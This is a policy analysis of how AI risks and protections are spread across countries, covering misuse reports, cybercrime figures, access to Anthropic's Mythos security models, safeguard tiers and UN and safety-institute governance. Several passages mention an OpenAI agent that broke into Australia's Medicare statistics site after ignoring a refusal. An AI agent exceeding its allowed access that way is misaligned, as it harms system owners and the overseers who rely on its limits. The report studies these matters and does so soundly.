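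Evidence of deliberate misuse covers more countries. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on users, including state propaganda bodies, criminals and commercial firms, who had used Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) notes that the report's case studies included Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali. None of these countries builds frontier models. This list doesn't show where the victims lived, though, since someone in one country can run an influence campaign aimed at another.

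Anthropic could describe these cases because it can see how customers use Claude, and it can also close their accounts. Monitoring in California therefore gives people in Mali some protection, which they would lose if the same customers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

### How much AI-assisted crime there is

INTERPOL's 2026 assessment of cybercrime in Africa, which draws on information from 36 countries, found that AI was involved in 55% of reported cybercrimes. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) reports that recorded losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million, and that 72% of the countries surveyed had scam centres.

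These figures show that AI-assisted crime is common in countries without frontier developers, but they don't show how much of it AI caused. A scam could count as AI-assisted because the scammer used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a message, even if it would have worked anyway. Reported losses can also rise because more victims go to the police. The scam centres also show that much of the crime is local, even when the model comes from abroad.

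Australia's figures are also hard to interpret. Its cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, up 80% from the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The agency says AI has helped criminals and foreign governments attack at greater scale. But the number of warnings depends on how closely the agency watches as well as on how many attacks there are. A country whose agency issued 50 warnings could face fewer attacks than Australia or detect fewer of them.

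### Who received a warning

On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both cyber attack and defence within months. They advised organisations to install security updates faster, take unnecessary systems off the internet, replace outdated ones and rehearse their response to a breach.

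The Five Eyes intelligence alliance's statement was public, and the South African news site Daily Maverick published a Reuters report on it the next day. The report, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026), called the statement light on details and mostly a repetition of standard advice. Some countries outside the alliance had acted earlier. On 26 April, India's national computer emergency response team issued a high-severity advisory about models that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. In May, Singapore's cybersecurity commissioner wrote an open letter to every owner of critical infrastructure, according to the country's Cyber Security Agency.

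General advice therefore spread well beyond the countries with frontier developers. The agencies that signed the statement say the way they share threat information is critical to their collective security, but an agency in Accra or Dhaka has no right to the same detailed intelligence.

A warning also has to lead to action. The head of Australia's national cybersecurity centre signed the June statement, which called unsupported old systems easy targets. An OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics site, a legacy system, four days before the statement, and the site stayed online for another 12 weeks.

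### Why the most attacked countries may not lose the most

Exposure is how often attacks and accidents reach a country. Vulnerability is how much harm each one does. For money, the relation is simple:

expected loss = number of incidents × average loss per incident

Rich, connected countries are probably more exposed, because they have more money to steal and more records online. In 2024 an attack on one company, the electronic prescription service MediSecure, exposed the personal and health information of around 12.9 million people, nearly half of Australia's population.

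Countries with fewer people to respond to cyberattacks may lose more per attack, because intruders have longer to do damage. Suppose a rich country suffers 1,000 attacks a year at an average cost of $20,000, and a poorer one suffers 200 at $60,000. The rich country loses $20 million and the poorer one $12 million. But if the rich country's economy is twenty times larger, the poorer country's loss is twelve times as large relative to its economy. These numbers are invented, and real data could show a smaller difference or none.

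A software flaw can expose every country on the same day. In October 2026 governments and companies rushed to repair critical flaws, found with an OpenAI model, in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. An organisation that installs the repair in two days is at far less risk than one that takes six weeks. According to an opinion article published in April in South Africa's TechCentral, many of the country's organisations still take weeks to install updates, its public sector is dangerously far behind, and the government's Cybersecurity Hub has never operated at serious scale. Singapore, by contrast, held a national exercise in 2025 with almost 500 participants from 11 critical sectors, and requires all operators of critical infrastructure to obtain a cybersecurity certificate by the end of 2027.

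Singapore's preparations show effort but don't prove that its hospitals would survive an attack. Australia missed the Medicare breach even though it had a round-the-clock security centre.

Low use of AI reduces some risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If few people ask chatbots for medical advice, few can be harmed by bad answers. Low use also lowers the risk from faulty systems that governments or companies deploy locally. It gives much less protection against outside attackers, who can use AI against a bank even if the bank doesn't use AI itself.

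### Why few reports from a country are weak evidence of safety

An incident enters a public database only after someone detects it, someone discloses it, journalists report it, and the database's maintainers find the report, which is usually in English.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 incidents in a year.

| Share that passes each step | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the incident | 50% | 20% |
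| Someone discloses it | 50% | 20% |
| Journalists report it | 80% | 50% |
| The database's staff find the report | 80% | 30% |
| Incidents in the database | 160 | 6 |

Country A would appear to have almost 27 times as many incidents as Country B, although the real numbers are equal. The percentages are illustrative, but a very large gap does not require extreme ones.

The response to the Medicare breach nearly failed at the first step, even though Australia is a rich English-speaking country. OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of its own test and training runs. The Australian press then obtained the company's email, and a senator's request led to the release of almost 100 pages of government messages. If the same agent had broken into a statistics site in a country without a working security inbox, the only evidence might still be on OpenAI's servers. According to Orembo, Costa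 Rica's minister described this concentration of evidence in Geneva.

A lack of incident reports doesn't prove that a country has suffered hidden harm. Some countries may have few incidents because they have few systems to attack. Researchers could investigate by, for example, checking the server records of government websites in several countries that have reported no incidents.

### Which risks have crossed a border

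Accidents with AI agents have crossed a border at least once, as the Medicare documents show in unusual detail. Deliberate misuse has also crossed borders, although nobody has a reliable measure of how much extra crime AI causes in any country. Little evidence exists on whether people in poorer countries lose more from accidents or misuse than people in rich ones. They plausibly do, because responders are scarcer there, but the countries where the difference would be largest collect the least data.

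Concern about the gravest risks rests on argument rather than past events. No AI-assisted pandemic has happened. If one did, it would probably reach every country, as other pandemics have, so the doubt is about how much a model would help someone start it. The claim that an AI system could escape human control and harm people everywhere has even less precedent. The agent in the Medicare case ignored a refusal while looking up health statistics, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously but was far from a catastrophe.

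Whether risks spread more widely than protection depends on the kind of protection. By June 2026, basic security advice was available to almost everyone, but information about a particular breach was less widely available. For at least four weeks, OpenAI knew about a security hole in Services Australia's statistics site while the agency was unaware of it.

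## Who was given access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that searches software for security holes, but let only selected organisations use it. Such a model might have found the hole that an OpenAI agent later found in Services Australia's statistics site. Anthropic's decisions about access, and later the US government's, are the clearest recent evidence of who gets a protective AI tool early and who has to wait.

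### The first 50 organisations

Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

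Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public because attackers could use it to find flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access, but Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders can't tell how many were based elsewhere.

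Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Its reasons were partly geopolitical. In the launch announcement, it argued that such capabilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep a decisive lead in AI.

### What Britain could test and the EU could not

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published its assessment within a week of the launch. It found a large advance over earlier models but could not tell whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's "cyber ranges", which simulate multi-step attacks.

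Authorities in the European Union knew much less. POLITICO reporters spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company.

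Technical capacity is part of the explanation. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, can pay above normal government rates, and had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but in late 2025 it still had senior posts to fill and was hiring so slowly that candidates took other jobs. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, so a general refusal to deal with European regulators doesn't explain the difference.

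European law also gave regulators less power over Claude Mythos than over a product on sale. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had no binding authority over Anthropic because the company had not put the model on the market. A developer can therefore avoid some duties by judging a model too dangerous to sell, unless its internal use of the model is essential to a service it provides in the EU or affects people's rights there. The European Commission responded that it was examining how its laws applied.

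The case shows that a rich region with detailed AI rules can still depend on a company's goodwill. The British institute had no legal right to test the model either, but Anthropic had a reason to work with its staff.

### About 150 more organisations in June

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them as based in more than 15 countries and working in fields such as power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Many maintain software that other organisations rely on. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

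Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The most detailed list of countries comes from the Financial Times, which relied on one unnamed person. Durán, in *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, passes on these 15 countries:

| Region | Countries reported |
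|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| Asia | India, Japan, South Korea |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand |
| North America | Canada |
| Africa | None |
| Latin America | None |

India is the only country on the list from the Global South. The Free Press Journal cites Anthropic as the source for India's inclusion, but the company's announcement names no countries. The list may also be incomplete, since "more than 15" could include a country that the newspaper's source didn't mention.

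The Financial Times also named some members, including the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom; the financial networks Swift and Euroclear; NATO; and ENISA, which in April had declined to discuss its contacts with Anthropic. Swift carries payment messages between banks around the world, so repairs to its systems could protect bank customers in countries that have no members.

### India, Africa and Thailand

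Before India reportedly got access, its central bankers and finance officials were among those from several countries who hoped to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their financial systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Making of a Mythos*. India's emergency response team had also issued its advisory in April. The analysis considers access unequal, but argues that India also has to update or replace the old systems behind its critical infrastructure. Mythos could help attackers exploit the existing flaws in those systems sooner.

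No African government is known to have tested the model or obtained access in this period. In South Africa's public discussion, TechCentral warned in April about slow updates and weak public-sector security. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) also connects access to frontier AI with institutional capacity. Both are commentary and do not show what officials in Pretoria or Nairobi asked for in private.

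Thailand is also missing from the reported list. After Anthropic offered more ways to use Mythos in August, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, explained them to Thai readers in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. ThaiCERT said that security teams could apply for reduced safeguards and that open-source projects could apply for funding. Any national response team could do the same at almost no cost.

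### Who lost access on 12 June and who got it back first

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on 9 June. Three days later it shut off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them on national security grounds. GovConWire notes that parts of the US National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that all of them were American. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, named them in an attachment to a letter and kept the right to change the list. *Mythos 5 Is Back, But the Government's Approval Model Has Changed* (2026) adds that the listed organisations'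 foreign employees could also use the model. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while a water company in France could not.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, American and foreign. On 1 July, Anthropic added a note that access to both models was restored, but it did not specify whether this included partners abroad. Its announcements in August and October gave no date for restoring those partners' access.

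These two weeks are the strongest evidence that nationality affected access. Anthropic had chosen partners partly by how many people depended on their software, and Samsung and Swift were just as important after 12 June as before. But the US government decided the order of access, and it put American organisations ahead of them.

### From invitations to applications

In August, Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Security companies could build the model into their products in the same way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the danger is much lower when users receive only a repair or an alert, because they can't ask the model to write an attack.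 The company also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

A hospital in Accra could benefit from Mythos 5 through such a product even if Anthropic would never have invited it to join Glasswing. The hospital would still have to pay for the product and provide the code to scan.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let approved security workers use less restricted models with reduced safeguards. The new programme covers Mythos 5.1 and later models, and organisations can apply instead of waiting for an invitation. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the three levels work as follows.

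| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

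The access levels greatly affect what a model will do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model it sells to the public, 50 attempts at simulated attacks under each of several settings. Ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model succeeded four times under Defense Access and 34 times under Red Team Access. These tests measured attacks, so the low score under Defense Access does not mean that the model is bad at finding or repairing flaws.

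Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, without safeguards, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of these attacks, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Ordinary customers already pay for a model that is at least as good on this test, but its filters block those skills. Access to them now depends as much on which safeguards Anthropic removes as on which model a customer can use.

The programme's rules do not list eligible countries. An individual researcher in Lagos can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation needs a business registration number. It must also use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and must replace, at least every seven days, the keys its programs use to reach the model. From 15 December 2026, the authentication must resist phishing, and long-lived keys will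 no longer be allowed.

Requirements for Red Team Access are harder to meet. A testing firm needs proof such as a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international body for response teams, or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two testers with professional certificates, and can document its services and recent work. All applicants at this level must confirm that they run background checks and control their own devices. These precautions are sensible for people who will use a model to attack computers, but they favour organisations that already have good security.

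An approved firm's staff can use Claude to test customers' systems and give them finished reports if Anthropic separately approves this work. A security company in Nairobi could then serve clinics that would never pass the checks themselves.

Specialized Access is awkward for foreign governments because Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. A foreign central bank that wants to run the most dangerous kinds of test on its payment system would have to tell an American company, and probably American officials, what it wants to attack and why. Anthropic believes most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this level because Defense Access covers their work.

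The other condition is that Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to watch for misuse. A ministry's prompts might contain its code and descriptions of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic exempts some customers and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, a government worried about American access to its data has a reason not to apply.

Price is less of an obstacle than it was. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic now charges $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. A search that would have cost $10,000 at the old price now costs $3,200 if it uses the same number of tokens.

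### Flaws in shared software and in local software

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. It had found less than a tenth as many two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Firefox users in Bolivia get these fixes with the next update, although Bolivia had no known part in Glasswing.

Mozilla's work doesn't fix flaws in custom software, such as a bank's private payment software or a patient database that a local contractor wrote for one country's health ministry. Someone with access to the code has to search for the flaws, check the results, and write and install the repairs. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which directly benefited the bank and its customer.

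A single repair to a hospital records system shared by a dozen poorer countries could protect all of them, but only if someone chooses to search the system for flaws. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that underpin much of the internet. A list chosen on that basis might never include the hospital system.

Finding the flaws has become easier than fixing them. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had rated 6,202 possible flaws in open-source projects as serious. Security firms and Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be serious, so more than a third of those checked were false or overstated. They then had to check whether each flaw had already been fixed and write a report for the volunteers or staff who maintain the project. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down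 because they could not keep up.

| What the count covers | Flaws | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| One version of Firefox | 271 | 271 |
| Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers, count published in June | 1,596 | 97 |
| All verified flaws from partners (April to July) and Anthropic's open-source scans (April to October) | About 134,500 | More than 9,300 |

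The June count comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). For the last row, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports 129,000 flaws found by partners and 5,500 found by Anthropic's scans. More than 33,000 of them were serious. The repair count comes from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

The repair rate of about 7%, found by dividing 9,300 by 134,500, is unreliable because one update can repair several flaws. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) also explains that the figures come from only 33 reports, by organisations that classified their findings differently. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

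Most of the evidence for Glasswing's success comes from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can check little of it. The security company VulnCheck searched the public register of software flaws and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing. The larger totals could still be right, because companies often fix their own systems without a public entry and new flaws are usually kept secret for up to 90 days.

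Partners, who mainly searched their own systems, found about 96% of the flaws in the latest total. Some partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, sell software worldwide, so many of their repairs will reach customers in other countries. The published figures don't separate flaws in such software from flaws in private systems, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit has reached countries without partners.

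Shared patches also create work for the people who install them. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a clinic that is slow to install it may be in more danger than before the flaw became known.

Local software requires even more work. Suppose a ministry gets access and Mythos finds 40 serious flaws in its database. If the ministry's only programmer needs two days to check and repair each one, the job will take 16 working weeks. Access would still be valuable, because the programmer could start with the worst flaw, but most of the protection would depend on whether the ministry could pay for those 16 weeks.

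### Need, alliances and markets

The best case for a small first group is that a few companies make software that billions of people use. If Anthropic had to choose 50 organisations, helping Microsoft or the Linux Foundation would protect more Kenyans than helping one Kenyan bank. Anthropic also had no safeguards strong enough for a public release in April, and every extra user added some risk of misuse. It expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June, so it had good reason to start with the most widely used software.

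This argument explains the eleven named partners well, but it works less well for the operators of power, water and health services that joined in June, since much of what they run is local. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria each have more than 200 million people, so an attack on a national payment or power system in any of them could plausibly affect 100 million. None of the three is on the reported list, which includes New Zealand, a country of about 5 million people.

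The list fits American alliances more closely. Nine of the 15 countries are in NATO, and Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea have long-standing security ties with the United States. Only India and Switzerland are outside both groups. Anthropic had written in May that it would work with "US and allied governments" on the expansion, and it consulted the US government before choosing the new members.

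Commercial reasons could have produced a similar list. Rich countries have more software companies, more existing Anthropic customers and more organisations that meet strict security rules. Nobody can separate the influence of markets from that of alliances without knowing who applied and who failed the security checks. Both probably narrowed the June group, although the decision on 26 June to put American organisations first was plainly political.

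Anthropic planned to include more countries later, and the October programme has removed the need for an invitation. But an organisation that joins in October has had six months less to repair its systems than one that joined in April. The delay harms organisations with few staff the most, because they need the most time to repair what they find.

OpenAI let approved defenders use its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through its Daybreak programme, which The Hacker News (2026) compares to Anthropic's verification programme. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to American organisations, OpenAI limited a preview of its new flagship model to partners the US administration had individually approved, according to The Next Web (2026). A foreign bank that Anthropic had turned away could therefore apply to OpenAI, but it still needed the US government's approval to use that summer's newest models.

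## Whether international bodies give more countries a say in AI safety

No foreign government had a vote when the US government decided in June 2026 who could use Mythos 5. Several international bodies now discuss how to test AI models and limit their dangers, and some of them are open to every country. Attending their meetings gives a government a say only if its presence changes what others test, what a standard contains or how a developer behaves.

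### The network of safety institutes

The network of government AI safety institutes is the international body closest to testing. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

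*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists the ten current members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, and neither was India, although it had hosted that year's global AI summit.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members in the network and place two of them, Kenya and Singapore, in the Global South. The network's own list has ten. Singapore is among the richest countries in the world, so if the Global South means lower- and middle-income countries, Kenya is the only member from it.

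Resources probably affect a member's influence as much as membership does. The institutes have an average budget of about $10 million and typically a few dozen staff, but Britain's has more than 100 technical staff. Britain and Singapore helped lead the joint tests of chatbots in ten languages and of AI agents, while Kenya mainly contributed knowledge of Swahili and local fraud.

Members also write methods together. In February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, which the American standards agency NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. By July they had completed their first full guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark that fits a test's purpose, how to bring out a model's full ability, what records to keep, and how to make two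 tests comparable.

Institutes can report very different results for the same model if they test it differently. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt would report a success rate of 20%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success would report about 89%.

Anyone can read the guidance, so a regulator in Peru can use it without joining, but only members helped write it. Individual institutes also published their own papers. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start with light tests and to settle beforehand which decision the result will inform. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete AI system under realistic conditions instead of the model alone. Such tests could catch some of the deployment risks that critics accuse the institutes of ignoring. Canada's institute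 argued for sharing as much as possible while withholding details that could help an attacker. If institutes share those details only with each other, countries outside the network will lack the information they most need to test for severe risks.

Orembo argues that countries outside the network lose the chance to test foreign systems. They do miss that chance in the joint exercises, but joining wouldn't give them early access to unreleased models, because each institute depends on its own voluntary arrangements with developers. The European Union is a member, yet European authorities knew far less than Britain about Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it.

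### The count of 118 countries

People who think international AI governance excludes most of the world often cite the figure of 118 countries. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The advisory body, a group of experts that the Secretary-General set up in October 2023, looked at which of the UN's 193 members had taken part in seven initiatives:

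- the OECD's AI Principles (2019);
- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023), from the AI summit in Britain;
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024), from the summit in South Korea.

It found that 118 countries had taken part in none of the seven initiatives and 21 in only one. The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had taken part in all seven. No other country could have done so, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only members could join. Two other countries took part in the remaining six.

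The number that took part in none is more informative, particularly by region.

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and regional efforts such as the African Union's AI strategy. It also treats a country that endorsed a finished text the same as one that spent two years drafting a convention, so it measures participation better than influence.

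The count of 118 countries is also now out of date. Costa Rica's science minister repeated it in July 2026 at a UN meeting that 163 countries attended. Even if every absent country was one of the 118, about 88 of the 118 sent a delegation.

### The UN's scientific panel

That meeting was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a single resolution in August 2025 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The panel reviews the evidence on AI each year, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue.

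The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Candidates answered an open call and went through an independent review. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The UN says the members come from every region, which makes the panel much more diverse than the institutes' network. However, they serve as individuals, so a scientist from Dhaka would not represent Bangladesh's government.

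A diverse panel still has to rely on the evidence that exists. In Geneva, one member said the panel had documented 40 governance models and sets of ethical guidelines, but few had been tested to see whether they work. The companies that develop the AI had usually done the testing. The panel's 40 scientists, who come from around the world, can judge this evidence more fairly than the companies can, but they can't replace it.

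### What happened in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador chaired the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table". More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

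The meeting's organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, and EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a copy of the UN's press release, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Giving every government a seat may therefore move the agenda away from testing frontier models and towards access to technology and skills.

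Some of those governments said what they wanted at the session on safety. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* is an automatic transcript of that session, so its exact wording is unreliable. The Pakistani delegate who objected to standards written by a few was technology minister Shaza Fatima, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *AI systems must be developed, used in full compliance with international law*. She wanted countries to develop safety norms as equals under the UN. She also argued that a country can't trust a system it can't check, so the ability to test AI is itself part of safety.

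South Africa's delegate accepted that existing frameworks, including the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act, had helped establish a shared baseline, but called for better coordinated and more inclusive governance. The delegate warned that rules could otherwise reinforce inequalities.

Costa Rica's minister, who co-chaired the session, made the most specific proposal. She wanted governments to agree before the next Dialogue on common terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and ways to test models in many languages. Countries could later recognise each other's tests and audits. A Costa Rican ministry could then rely on a South Korean test if the test covered the languages and uses that matter in Costa Rica.

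An adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out that nothing guarantees the lessons from a safety failure in one country will reach regulators elsewhere. Less than three weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics site, and Australia did not learn of it until September.

An open meeting can still be hard to attend. Geetha Raju, who works at a responsible AI centre in India, could not get a visa in time for one, so a colleague read her statement on incident reporting.

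The Dialogue's main product was a summary by its co-chairs. They observed four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that AI's benefits depend on building countries' capacity as well as giving them access. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI. The summary doesn't bind any government or company.

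Countries also still differed over human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, found no mention of them in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all stressed them. According to the analysis, the theme most likely to produce commitments is access to AI technology and the ability to set conditions on it. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

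### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The UN panel's work overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition lists Bengio as first author. The safety report's lead writer told the Geneva session that hundreds of experts contribute each year. The UN panel considers many kinds of AI, while the safety report covers the frontier risks of general-purpose systems in more depth.

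Galdon Clavell and Magaard use the 2025 edition as evidence of the institutes' priorities, but they seem to be wrong in describing it as the first report by the institutes' network. A British minister said in Geneva that her government provides the report's secretariat, and she spoke of the network as a separate body that Britain chairs. Britain's role in both may explain the confusion. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's complaint that the report gives no specific direction for AI evaluation in the Global South may still be fair, but it applies to the report's writers rather than to the institutes.

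### The summit in India

The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports that the final declaration called secure and trustworthy AI the foundation of public trust and economic benefits. Experts criticised it for offering voluntary initiatives instead of concrete pledges. A research network on AI safety in the Global South also launched at the summit.

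The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." To set rules for frontier developers, any international body must therefore either persuade the US government, which has the most power over them, or act against its wishes.

### China's new organisation and the US–China dialogue

China has publicly taken the opposite position. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) calls for a global system centred on the UN and argues that export controls leave less room for countries to cooperate. The report's two leaders work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge, and most of its contributors come from Chinese companies and institutes.

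Founding states signed the agreement for the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Nukta's *Pakistan backs inclusive global AI governance at Shanghai conference* (2026). Pakistan is a founding member, and its government hopes for wider access to technology and more help for developing countries. Dawn's *Shifting geopolitics of tech* (2026) suggests that Pakistan seek joint research, training, computing infrastructure and technology transfer from the other members.

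These would meet more of the needs governments listed before the Geneva meeting than a guide to evaluation would, but they could also increase Pakistan's dependence on Chinese technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as facing a difficult choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese models, neither of which they fully control.

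Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the United States and China as moving apart that summer. In September, however, they agreed to talk. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

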